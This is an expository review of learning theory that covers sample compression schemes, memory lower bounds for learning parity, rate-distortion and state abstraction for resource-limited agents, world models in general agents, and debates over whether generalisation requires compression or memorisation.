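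The proof that a small compression scheme generalises counts hypotheses, as the Occam bound does. A thousand examples contain about 500,000 subsets of at most two, so the procedure can produce at most that many hypotheses. Each depends on at most two examples, which leaves at least 998 to test it. A given hypothesis with error above $\varepsilon$ passes that test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{998}$. Multiplying this by 500,000 bounds the probability that any such hypothesis passes, and the bound is below 1% when $\varepsilon$ is 1.8%. The learner's actual error is far smaller, about 0.05%. For a scheme of size $k$ and $m$ examples, the expected error is of order $k\log(m/k)/m$, a result that *A New Lower Bound for Agnostic Learning with Sample Compression Schemes* (2018) credits to Littlestone, Floyd and Warmuth.

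Littlestone and Warmuth asked whether every learnable class has such a scheme. For yes-or-no questions, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which rules from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Thresholds have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold gives yes for a number and no for a larger one. Almost thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that every class with finite VC dimension has a scheme of size $2^{O(d)}$, which does not depend on how many examples the learner started with.

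For any weighting of the examples, some hypothesis learned from a few of them is correct on most of the weight. A minimax argument from game theory then gives a collection of such hypotheses in which, for each example, a clear majority is correct. Because $d$ is finite, a collection of fixed size is enough. The scheme stores the examples used to learn each hypothesis, records which examples belong to which hypothesis, and reconstructs the labels by majority vote.

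The guarantee is weak for large $d$ because a size that grows exponentially with $d$ could exceed a trillion examples at $d = 40$, and the compressed sample might then be the whole original sample. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) reports that some classes need at least $d$ examples, and Littlestone and Warmuth conjectured that a size of order $d$ is always enough. In *Optimally compressing VC classes* (2022), Chase announced a proof that $d$ examples are always enough, but an empty version replaced the paper the next day.

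David, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016), in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression*, showed that one can convert any learning algorithm for classification into one that compresses $m$ examples to roughly $\log m$. They also showed that in linear regression, where answers are numbers and errors come in degrees, a class can be learnable without having an exact compression scheme, because the best-fitting line generally depends on all the points. Learnability and compression are equivalent here too if the reconstructed predictor only has to fit the examples approximately as well as the best one in the class.

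The answer also changes if compression means that the learner's output carries little information about the particular sample it learned from. According to *Average-Case Information Complexity of Learning* (2018), learning then implies compression on average over the rules in the class, but not for the worst rule.

A small sample compression scheme may not fit in a small agent, because its size is only the number of examples it keeps. Each example may be very long, and the size excludes the reconstruction procedure. A class that contains only the coin-toss function has a scheme of size zero, since there is nothing to learn, but the reconstruction procedure has to include the 137-gigabyte table. The converse theorems therefore show that a learner can discard most of its examples, but not that what it learns has a short description.

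### When the rule fits but learning it does not

Parity shows the difference between keeping few examples and having a short rule. Suppose the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the $n$ input bits. Naming the subset takes $n$ bits. A sample compression scheme keeps up to $n$ examples of $n+1$ bits each, and the label of any other example in the sample can be found by adding labels of the kept examples modulo 2. For $n = 40$, the rule takes 40 bits and the kept examples take up to 1,640.

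A learner with plenty of memory finds the subset quickly. Each example is a linear equation in $n$ unknowns, so slightly more than $n$ random examples usually determine the subset, and Gaussian elimination finds it. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) gives the storage this requires as $(n+1)^2$ bits. A learner with little more than $n$ bits can instead hold one candidate subset at a time, test it on fresh examples and try another when it fails. For $n = 40$, this takes about a trillion examples.

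Raz (2016), in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory*, proved that any learner with less than $n^2/25$ bits of memory, whatever its method, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with $n$. Roughly, each state of the memory corresponds to a set of equations that the learner knows about the subset. The learner can reach a particular state that contains a lot of knowledge only if the random examples happen to match that state's equations many times, and each match is exponentially unlikely. The chance of reaching any one such state is so small that the total over all the states the memory can hold is still negligible. Most of the proof shows that a learner gains little by organising its memory in some other way.

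When $n$ is a million, the subset takes 125 kilobytes to write down, while $n^2/25$ bits is 5 gigabytes. An agent with one gigabyte could store the finished rule 8,000 times over but could not learn it from any feasible number of examples. (Raz leaves the constant in the exponent unspecified, so the theorem gives no exact number of examples.) The condition $K \le C$, that the shortest adequate description fits within the agent's capacity, is therefore not enough. The agent may also need room for a much larger set of partial results while it is finding that description.

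The theorem assumes that the learner cannot return to an example unless it has stored it, but similar limits hold when the learner can go over the same data more than once. Garg, Raz and Tal showed in 2019 that even with two passes, a learner with much less than $n^{1.5}$ bits needs at least about $2^{\sqrt n}$ examples, and *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) extends the quadratic memory requirement to any fixed number of passes. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees only inputs and final answers. The problem would be easier if a teacher supplied intermediate steps.

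The memory requirement applies only during learning. Gaussian elimination on a million unknowns needs at most about 125 gigabytes, so a machine with that much memory could find the subset and pass it to the one-gigabyte agent as a 125-kilobyte file.

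## What an agent with too little capacity should keep and discard

Copying a finished policy from a bigger machine only helps if the policy fits within the agent's capacity. When no optimal policy fits, the agent must use a worse one, and lossy compression is a way of choosing which mistakes to accept. Shannon's rate-distortion theory treats this choice as a trade-off between rate and distortion. The rate is how many bits the compressed version keeps about the original, and the distortion is how bad the resulting errors are on average, on whatever scale one chooses. For an agent, only errors that make it act worse matter.

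### Rate and distortion for an agent

Turner and colleagues apply the theory to a Markov decision process, the standard model of acting over time. At each step the agent is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a new state. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. An agent with unlimited capacity would follow an optimal policy $\pi^*$. A limited agent chooses actions based on an internal state $\tilde S$ instead of the real state $S$, and an encoder $\phi$ sets the probability of each internal state given the real one.

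The rate is then the mutual information $I(S;\tilde S)$, the average number of bits that the internal state carries about the real one. For distortion, they compare the limited agent's action probabilities $\pi^\phi$ with those of $\pi^*$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero if the two match, and infinite if the agent never takes an action that $\pi^*$ sometimes takes. The least distortion possible at rate $R$ is

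$$D(R)=\min_{\phi:\ I(S;\tilde S)\le R}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid S)\,\|\,\pi^\phi(\cdot\mid\tilde S)\big)\Big].$$

The agent's capacity is $R$, and the task's complexity $R^*$ is the smallest rate at which $D(R)=0$. (Neither counts the storage that the policy takes up.) Turner and colleagues prove that an agent with the best encoder for its capacity loses at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{D(R)}}{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

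of expected total reward compared with $\pi^*$. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, which turns the divergence into a limit on how far the action probabilities can differ. One factor of $1-\gamma$ adds up the losses over time, and the other allows for wrong actions that lead to states $\pi^*$ would not have visited.

The bound is vacuous even at small distortions. With $\gamma=0.9$, total reward can't exceed 10, and the bound passes 10 when $D(R)$ exceeds 0.02 nats, or 0.03 bits. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen at low rates and suggest using a different inequality there. But the alternative is tighter only when the distortion is above about 1.6 nats, where both bounds exceed the largest possible loss unless $\gamma$ is below about 0.1. For most purposes, the theorem establishes that less distortion permits less loss, but not how much an agent will actually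 lose.

In Turner and colleagues' corridor with rewards on both sides, the agent needs 1 bit if it has to go each way equally often. With no bits, it can't tell states apart, so it has to use the same action probabilities everywhere. Turner and colleagues describe such an agent as forced to specialise in one direction. Under their distortion measure, however, "always right" has infinite distortion, because $\pi^*$ sometimes goes left. Distortion is lowest when the agent goes right as often as $\pi^*$ does. If $\pi^*$ goes right 70% of the time, the agent should go right with probability 0.7, for a distortion of 0.88 bits. If each choice were independent, this would be correct 58% of the time, whereas "always right" would be correct 70% of the time. $D(R)$ therefore identifies the limited agent that most closely imitates an optimal one, which isn't always the limited agent that earns the most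 reward.

### Specialising, hedging and collapsing

Turner and colleagues used a three-by-three grid in their experiments. The agent starts in the centre and can move up, down, left or right. The reward appears in one of two border cells, and the state includes which one, so there are 18 states. They varied the positions of the two cells, how often each contains the reward (50:50 or 70:30) and the agent's capacity, and computed the best encoder in each case.

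When one goal is easier to reach than the other, an agent with low capacity specialises in the easier one. If the reward is either in a corner, two moves away, or on a neighbouring edge, one move away, the agent favours the edge, and does so more strongly when the reward is there 70% of the time. If the goals are equally easy to reach, as with two opposite edges, the agent heads for each with probability one half, which Turner and colleagues call a "coverall" strategy. Hedging also helps the agent get the reward, because an agent that always moves up never reaches the lower edge, while one that chooses at random can still get there after a wrong first move. Turner and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could explain why some mosquitoes specialise in humans, who have little hair, while others also bite cows, birds and lizards.

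The task is most complex when the two goals are in opposite corners, because they require opposite moves and each takes several steps to reach. As capacity falls, the agent's behaviour on this task approaches a random walk. But complexity alone doesn't determine how badly a limited agent does. When the goals are at opposite edges, 1 bit is enough for nearly perfect behaviour, since the agent only needs to know whether to go up or down. Below 1 bit, no good way of grouping the states is left, and performance drops sharply. Adjacent corners are more complex than opposite edges, but at very low capacity the agent does better with adjacent corners. If both corners are at the top, for example, moving up helps wherever the reward is.

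These calculations start from $\pi^*$, which an agent that is still learning doesn't have. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses a distortion that does not refer to it. Two combinations of state and action are close if they bring similar rewards and lead to similar states. For an agent that works on a simplified version of its task, the error in its estimate of any state's value is then at most

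$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\text{learning error}+\text{abstraction error}\big).$$

The learning error is how far the agent is from solving the simplified task, and the abstraction error is how much that task differs from the real one. Rosas concludes that an agent should start with a coarse version of the task and refine it once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, because more practice on the same version would then help little.

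Rosas tried this rule on three small benchmark tasks and measured how much information the agent retained when it first reached an optimal policy. This was equivalent to 32% of all state-action pairs in a grid of four rooms, 16% in a taxi task, and 13% in a task with a key and a door. Merging only exactly equivalent pairs would have left 95%, 33% and 20%. In the four rooms the agent could ignore mainly differences between positions, and in the taxi task mainly differences between actions, because picking up and dropping off matter in only a few places. In another task, where the agent keeps a ring of computers running by rebooting one at a time, the share it had to retain fell as the ring grew. These tasks were all small enough to write out as complete tables. The percentages show how much an agent could discard, but the method doesn't yet help an agent that has no room for the full table.

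### Warm and cold on an infinite lattice

A coarse abstraction may also help an agent with tasks larger than any it has practised. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) examines this with a version of the game hot and cold. The agent moves one step at a time on an infinite lattice and observes only whether each step took it closer to a hidden goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). A table of positions would be infinite, but Mustakim and Lehnert point out that eight movement directions are enough for nearly optimal play. If a step up and a step to the right were both warm, the goal lies up and to the right, however far away it is.

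To analyse such cases, Mustakim and Lehnert treat every possible history of actions and observations as a state, and an abstraction as a way of grouping histories. Some language-model agents group histories in this sense when they replace a long record with a short summary. The rewards and transition probabilities of a group only approximate those of its members. Earlier definitions limited the largest error for any member. Mustakim and Lehnert instead average the errors, weighting each history by how often the agent visits it under a particular policy, with later visits discounted. They call the result a successor-weighted model reduction.

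One example is a long corridor with a reward at the left end. If the agent lumps together every cell except the rewarding one, its simplified model gives each step left the same small chance of reaching the reward. The model is badly wrong about the last cell before the reward, where the chance is 1, so a worst-case definition would reject the grouping. But an agent that walks left passes through that cell only once, so the average error is small, and two abstract states are enough under an average-case definition. The drawback is that the abstraction depends on the policy. If the agent always walks right, it never meets the reward, and the average-case definition would allow the whole corridor to collapse into one state.

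Mustakim and Lehnert's main theorem concerns an agent that learns from one set of starting points and then faces another, possibly with no overlap. Its loss of discounted reward on the test task, compared with an optimal policy, is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{d}\Big[\underbrace{\|\varepsilon_r\|_d+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon_p\|_d}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\|\varepsilon'_r\|_{\bar d}+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\|\varepsilon'_p\|_{\bar d}}_{\text{estimation error}}\Big].$$

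Here $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are the errors in rewards and transition probabilities from grouping histories. The primed versions are the corresponding differences between the simplified training and test tasks. $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. The sum runs over the visit frequencies $d$ of the optimal and learned policies on the test task, and $\bar d$ is $d$ summed within each group.

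Finer grouping can reduce the approximation error, but it makes the agent more likely to enter groups during testing that it never visited in training. Mustakim and Lehnert estimate this risk by assuming that visit frequencies in training and testing are independent and random. With $n$ groups and $T$ training steps, the expected fraction of test time spent in unfamiliar groups is $(n-1)/(T+n-1)$. After 1,000 training steps, that is 0.7% for 8 groups and 50% for 1,001.

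In an experiment on the lattice, the agent remembered its last few steps. A dictionary, built from all the starting points within three steps of the goal, listed which actions were best after each remembered sequence. The agent then started 50 steps from the goal. With a memory of one or two steps, it made many mistakes. Four steps worked best, and longer memories did worse, mainly because the current sequence was more often missing from the dictionary, in which case the agent moved at random.

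Mustakim and Lehnert infer that "resource-constrained architectures may actually be necessary" for this kind of generalisation. Their theorem only sets an upper limit on the loss, so it doesn't prove this. An agent with many abstract states could have a large limit and still lose very little. The experiment shows that extra detail hurts an agent that treats every unfamiliar sequence as unrelated to what it knows. If the dictionary had used the last four steps whenever a longer sequence was missing, it could have kept all its long entries without this harm.

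They also derive a U-shaped relation between the number of abstract states $n$ and the test loss, but only the rising side has a sound derivation. The falling side requires the approximation error to shrink as $n$ grows. For transition probabilities, a lemma in their appendix limits this error only to the order of $n^{-1/(n|A|)}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, which rises towards 1 once $n$ exceeds 3.

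### How generality limits what an agent can discard

The agent on the lattice can ignore its position because it plays only one game. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can pursue a wide enough range of goals can't ignore how its environment works. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that every state is reachable from every other, that the rules never change and that the agent always sees the current state. The agent's policy is deterministic and chooses each action from the goal and the history so far. A goal is either a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching a certain state, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

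It doesn't matter how the agent works or how it learned. From its choices alone, one can estimate the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to any other given state, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The procedure in effect offers the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent can aim for the door to open at most $r$ times in 100 presses, or more than $r$ times, and its first action reveals which goal it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses the likelier goal. It bets on "more than $r$" when $r$ is low and "at most $r$" when $r$ is high, switching near the expected number of openings. If it switches at 30, the probability that a press opens the door is about 0.3.

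For $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of 101 subgoals and 0.02 for goals of 1,001. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of 1,001 subgoals still reveals $P$ to within 0.07. Richens and colleagues note that their proof uses only a small subset of the goals, so the agent doesn't have to do well on every goal.

The theorem requires less of agents with modest abilities. If a transition has probability $P=0.001$, then with 101 subgoals and $\delta=0.1$ the permitted error is nearly five times $P$, so the agent does not need to know about such rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the immediate result of its next action without its choices revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities. The agent is only required to model the environment when goals take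 several steps.

The procedure was tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error in the recovered model still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the length of the longest goal the agent could handle with an average failure rate of 4%.

The theorem sets a floor under compression. A fixed, short program can turn the agent's policy into a model of the environment, so the policy can't have a much shorter description than the shortest one of a sufficiently accurate model. This floor depends on how complicated the environment's rules are, and not directly on the number of states. On an ordinary grid, the rule that each move shifts the agent by one cell unless there is a wall in the way works equally well for nine cells or nine billion. In an environment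 with 20 states and 5 actions whose transition probabilities follow no pattern, there are 1,900 independent numbers, and a sufficiently general agent has to hold an estimate of each. (Richens and colleagues stress that they have shown only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan.)

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided $\delta$ is below one half, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. The result holds even when all states look identical, because the goals still refer to the hidden states. To choose the better bet, the agent must know the odds, even if it never finds out whether it won. Cifuentes adds that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying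 world. An agent with too little capacity can discard distinctions that affect neither what it observes nor whether it succeeds.

What an agent can discard therefore depends on all its goals, and one extra task can change the answer a great deal. Suppose the agent on the lattice has to return to its starting point by a shortest route after finding the goal. The eight directions take 3 bits, but now the agent must also keep track of its distance and direction from the start. There are 5,101 lattice points within 50 steps of the start, so this takes about 12 bits. The number of points keeps growing with distance, so no finite set of abstract states would work at every scale. Searching for a second hidden goal, however, would require nothing new. As with Turner and colleagues' grids, an additional task needs little extra capacity if it calls for the same actions in the same situations, but a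 lot if the agent must tell apart situations that it could previously treat as one.

Richens and colleagues conclude that in environments too complicated to model accurately, no agent can guarantee success on long sequences of subgoals, and some learning during the task is unavoidable. The "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is always far more complex than the agent. If so, these limits apply to every real agent. It can be reliable over a narrower range of goals, or attempt a wide range and fail at some.

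## The case that generalisation does not need compression

An agent may have to compress its knowledge to fit it into memory, but it may succeed on new inputs for a different reason. Bennett (2023) makes the most direct case for this in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*. He argues that compression is neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation, and that an agent should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least among those that fit its examples.

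### Weak hypotheses and short ones

In Bennett's framework, an agent describes the world with a fixed vocabulary of tests, each true or false in a given state. A hypothesis is a set of tests that must all hold, and its length is the number of tests in the set. Its weakness is the number of statements in the agent's language that include all those tests.

Bennett's counterexample to "choose the shortest" uses four-bit strings. The first two bits are a question, the last two are the answer, and the correct answer copies the question. The agent has seen 11 answered with 11, and 01 answered with 01. Its vocabulary includes the tests $j$ (the third bit equals the first), $k$ (the fourth bit equals the second) and $z$, which is true only of 1111 and 0101. (The definitions of $j$ and $k$ come from an appendix to Bennett (2022), in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence*.) The shortest hypothesis,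 $\{z\}$, fits both examples with one test but permits no other strings, so its weakness is 2. The weakest hypothesis, $\{j,k\}$, needs two tests but also permits 1010 and 0000, so its weakness is 4. If the next question is 10, $\{j,k\}$ gives the correct answer and $\{z\}$ permits no answer.

A defender of compression can object that the example depends on having a one-word name for a special case. Without $z$, the agent would have to write "$j$, $k$, and the second bit is 1", which is longer than $\{j,k\}$. Bennett agrees that length depends on vocabulary. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) shows that all constraints can take equally simple forms. It attributes the usual link between simplicity and generalisation to confounding, because practical vocabularies tend to give weak constraints short forms.

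But weakness depends on vocabulary too. Add one more test, $m$: "either the second bit is 0, or $j$ and $k$ both hold". It fits both examples and permits 10 of the 16 possible strings, so it is weaker than $\{j,k\}$. For the question 10, however, it permits all four answers. $\{j,k\}$ was the better choice only because the agent had no way to express $m$. (Bennett's example also counts only complete strings. His formal definition includes partial descriptions, and if one counts those as well, $\{z\}$ comes out weaker than $\{j,k\}$, by 112 to 77.)

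Bennett tested the two rules on binary addition and multiplication. Each task had 16 eight-bit strings, with four bits for the input and four for the output, and the agent had to restore a missing bit. It saw some of the strings and then chose either the weakest or the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. The table gives the share of trials in which the chosen hypothesis reproduced all 16 strings exactly.

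| Strings seen | Addition, weakest | Addition, shortest | Multiplication, weakest | Multiplication, shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 11% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 27% | 13% | 16% | 8% |
| 14 | 68% | 24% | 46% | 21% |

Bennett summarises this as an advantage of between 1.1 and 5 times. The fivefold figure compares 5% with 1%, and the difference for addition with six strings is well within the margin of error. With 14 strings the advantage is clear, though the partial scores are closer. For addition, the weakest hypotheses recovered 98% of the strings on average and the shortest recovered 91%. The experiment measured length in one vocabulary, so it isn't a test of Kolmogorov complexity. The tasks were also so small that an agent could have stored every answer.

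Bennett also offers a proof, which assumes that all tasks are equally likely. Suppose a larger task contains the one the agent knows, and $A$ possible decisions lie outside the known part. The additional correct decisions could be any of the $2^A$ subsets of these. A hypothesis that permits $B$ of these $A$ decisions covers $2^B$ of the subsets, so its chance of success is $2^{B-A}$, which increases with weakness.

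It is odd that a uniform distribution should favour any hypothesis. If every set of answers is equally likely, the answers an agent has seen carry no information about the rest, and most tasks resemble the coin-toss function. The proof reaches its conclusion by counting more successes than Bennett's own definition allows. Under that definition, a hypothesis solves a task only if it permits exactly the correct decisions in that task's situations, so for any given set of situations, each hypothesis, however weak, solves just one task. The formula also counts tasks in which only some of the decisions the hypothesis permits are correct.

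Real tasks are unlikely to be uniform. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that a bias towards simple functions may help on structured data but will probably hurt on more random data. Which rule works better therefore depends on the tasks an agent meets.

Weakness is a more plausible guide when a question has many acceptable answers, as in generating images. Bennett (2026), in *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom*, renames it "freedom" and applies it to a training method in which a model produces several outputs for each example and learns only from the closest. Choosing models by freedom beat choosing them by validation score from the same trained pool in 29 of 30 cases. The freedom rule also had access to unlabelled inputs from the broader task, which may explain some of its advantage.

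### Rare cases that a learner has to memorise

Many datasets have a long tail of rare and atypical cases. Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may have to memorise the labels of these cases to get close to the best possible accuracy. He defines a label as memorised if the learner gets the example right after training on it but probably would not have otherwise.

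Suppose an agent learns to name birds from 10,000 labelled photographs. Half of all photographs, in training and afterwards, show one of ten common species. The other half are spread evenly over 10,000 rare species, so each rare species accounts for one photograph in 20,000. On average, 6,065 rare species never appear in training, 3,033 appear exactly once and 902 appear more than once. Assume that one photograph is enough to recognise a species later and that other species provide no clues. An agent that ignores every species it has seen only once can name the bird in at most 54.5% of new photographs. If it also memorises the species it has seen once, it can name the bird in 69.7%.

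Memorising those cases doesn't compress the training data, because each label takes as many bits to store as it saves. It helps only when the species turns up again. The agent also can't keep just the useful cases because, as *SoK* (2023) points out, a learner can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a valuable rare one during training.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated how much each training example in standard benchmarks affects accuracy on each test example. They found that memorisation had significant benefits for generalisation. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports further support from language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare features can help with new combinations of them.

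Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that some tasks force a learner to store almost everything about its rare examples. In one such task, each example has $d$ bits. Each category fixes the values of a small random subset of these bits, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one example of a category can't tell which bits are fixed, so its natural strategy is to store the whole example and compare new inputs with it. No learner with nearly optimal accuracy can store much less, because its model must hold a number of bits proportional to $nd$ when it learns from $n$ examples. Someone who already knew the categories could write an equally good model in roughly $n \log n \log d$ bits, so most of what the learner has to store is irrelevant to the task.

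Their second task is a simple version of predicting text. Each category has a secret string of $d$ random bits. An example shows the string up to a random point and asks for the next bit. A later example may stop anywhere, so the learner doesn't know which of the bits it has seen will matter. In the simplest case, with one category and no noise, a learner whose error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible must store on average at least

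$$\frac{d+1}{2}\,\big(1-h(2\varepsilon)\big)$$

bits, where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with the given probability. For $d = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 430 of the roughly 500 bits in an average example.

Brown and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on synthetic data from the first task. An attacker recovered over 97% of the bits of the one-off examples by querying the trained classifiers.

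These results apply when data are scarce relative to the number of categories. With 10,000 equally common categories and 10,000 examples, about 37% of the examples are the only one of their kind. With 150,000 examples, the expected number of such examples is only 0.05, and a learner can compare examples to find out which bits matter and discard the rest. In Raz's result on parity, the learner needs extra memory while it is learning but ends up with a short rule, whereas here the finished model has to be large until more data arrive. The proofs also assume that one category gives no information about another. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification for language and images, although they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* doubts whether such settings resemble typical datasets.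 *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) finds a similar need to memorise in other high-dimensional tasks where only one training example is relevant.

As with the nearest-neighbour learner, the stored examples still take up far less room than a full table. But the forced-memorisation results do refute the idea that the best learner always discards irrelevant detail. They also imply that an agent without room for that detail will be less accurate.

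The forum post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* raises a similar possibility for intelligence as a whole. Perhaps no single efficient method works across all real-world problems, and a generally intelligent agent is a collection of narrow skills with some means of choosing between them. The post's main evidence is from the human brain. Damage to one region can leave people unable to tell faces apart though they still recognise objects, and in a rarer condition people can tell faces apart but struggle to recognise objects. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. However, the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, which suggests a more general learning mechanism. The post describes its conclusions as exploratory and unconfident. "Compact" here means "not made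 of parts", so even if the post is right, a short learning procedure could still produce the whole collection. Each narrow skill also has to generalise, since people recognise familiar faces from angles they have never seen.

### Networks with more parameters than data

Modern neural networks often have far more parameters than training examples, and by classical standards they should memorise their data and fail on anything new. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones. Popular networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also did well on new images, even without the usual techniques for discouraging complexity.

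Classical theory explains good generalisation by limits on the range of functions a learner can produce. A learner that can fit random labels has no useful limit of that kind. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found that making a model larger can improve generalisation. As they increased capacity, test error fell, then rose until the model was just large enough to fit all its training data, then fell again.

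Another version of the compression argument is that a network generalises because each layer discards irrelevant detail about the input. Reversible networks challenge this version. Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Arnold Smeulders and Edouard Oyallon built i-RevNet in 2018 to test whether the loss is necessary. Each block splits its input into two halves, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs $x_2$ and $x_1 + F(x_2)$, where $F$ is a learned function. Because the output includes $x_2$, one can compute $F(x_2)$ and subtract it to recover $x_1$, so the block loses no information, whatever $F$ is. The network was nearly as accurate as comparable standard networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, although one could reconstruct the image from any layer before the final classification step.

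That last step still reduces a photograph to one of 1,000 labels, or about 10 bits, so the agent as a whole does merge many inputs into one situation. i-RevNet shows that this merging doesn't have to be gradual. The network's reversibility also doesn't affect how many bits it takes to describe the trained parameters.

A dispute over the "information bottleneck" also concerned whether generalisation needs compression. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had introduced the term for a compressed version of one variable that keeps only what is relevant to another. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks first learn to fit their labels, then spend most of training losing information about their inputs. They attributed good generalisation to this second phase. The following year, Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported that the phase appeared in networks of neurons whose output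 levels off at extreme values, but generally not in networks of the more common rectified linear units. They also reported that networks without the phase could generalise just as well.

The dispute was partly about how to measure the information. In a network without randomness, distinct inputs usually produce slightly different activations, so in principle almost nothing is lost. Researchers had grouped activations into bins, and the measured information dropped when many activations fell into the same bin. Tishby's group disputed Saxe's measurements, but in 2019 Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to make the information well defined and found that the apparent compression came from activations of the same class clustering together. In 2023, Kenji Kawaguchi and colleagues proved that retaining less information about inputs can tighten a bound on generalisation error. Losing information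 can therefore help, but the claim that networks generalise because they pass through a distinct compression phase has lost its main support.

Brown and colleagues point out that this dispute is about how a network transforms each new input, not how much its parameters retain about the training set. A network could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

### Whether a large network can have a short description

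Defenders of compression reply that a network with many parameters can still store little information. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes take about 166,000 bits to store. Real labels follow from patterns in the images, so the same network may need far fewer bits to fit them. Andrew Gordon Wilson develops this reply in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that a good general-purpose learner can express almost any function but is biased towards those with low Kolmogorov complexity. His guarantee of generalisation is the error-tolerant version of the Occam bound. A larger network can reach a simpler solution because it can represent more functions.

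Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this only looks like an application of Occam's razor. The classical theorems, like the proof of the Occam bound, depend on the range of functions available, not on how simple each one is. Suppose an agent is built with two coin-toss tables for the 40-bit task and has to find out which is correct. The tables disagree on about half of all inputs, so after 20 random examples the wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of still fitting. Once the agent has ruled it out, it answers all 1.1 trillion inputs correctly, using a function that has no short description.

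Wilson could answer that, given the two tables, one bit is enough to identify the correct one. The Occam bound, which *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) presents as a result about compressing the model, allows any code fixed in advance, so the length that matters for the bound is this one bit. But then "short" means short relative to what the agent already has, and the agent in this example needs 275 gigabytes for its tables. An agent whose task exceeds its memory couldn't store such tables.

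Sterkenburg and colleagues object mainly to the dependence on a code. Bounds of Wilson's kind are only tight if the models that fit the data are compressible in the chosen code, and no theorem guarantees that they will be. They may be compressible because the world is simple in the relevant way, or because people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns to find. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the first explanation too sweeping to achieve much, and don't commit to any explanation. The bound can therefore certify that a particular network will generalise once someone has measured its description length, but it doesn't explain why such networks are compressible.

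Wilson's reply is true by definition if the only evidence that a network has a short description is that it generalises. It also can't be refuted just by failing to find a short description. To make it testable, researchers have to specify a code before training and measure description lengths in that code without using the test results. If the reply is right, then among networks that fit their training data equally well, those with shorter descriptions will make fewer errors on new data.

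*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports an experiment close to such a test. The experiment trained small networks on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs, whose full tables have only 128 entries, and measured each function's complexity separately, for instance with the Lempel–Ziv method used in file compression. Networks generalised worse on more complex functions, even among functions that output yes for exactly half their inputs. However, they also generalised well on some non-random functions with the highest possible Lempel–Ziv complexity. The paper suggests that the networks' bias reflects a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel–Ziv captures. That may be correct, but the stronger notion would need to predict new results before it could count as evidence.

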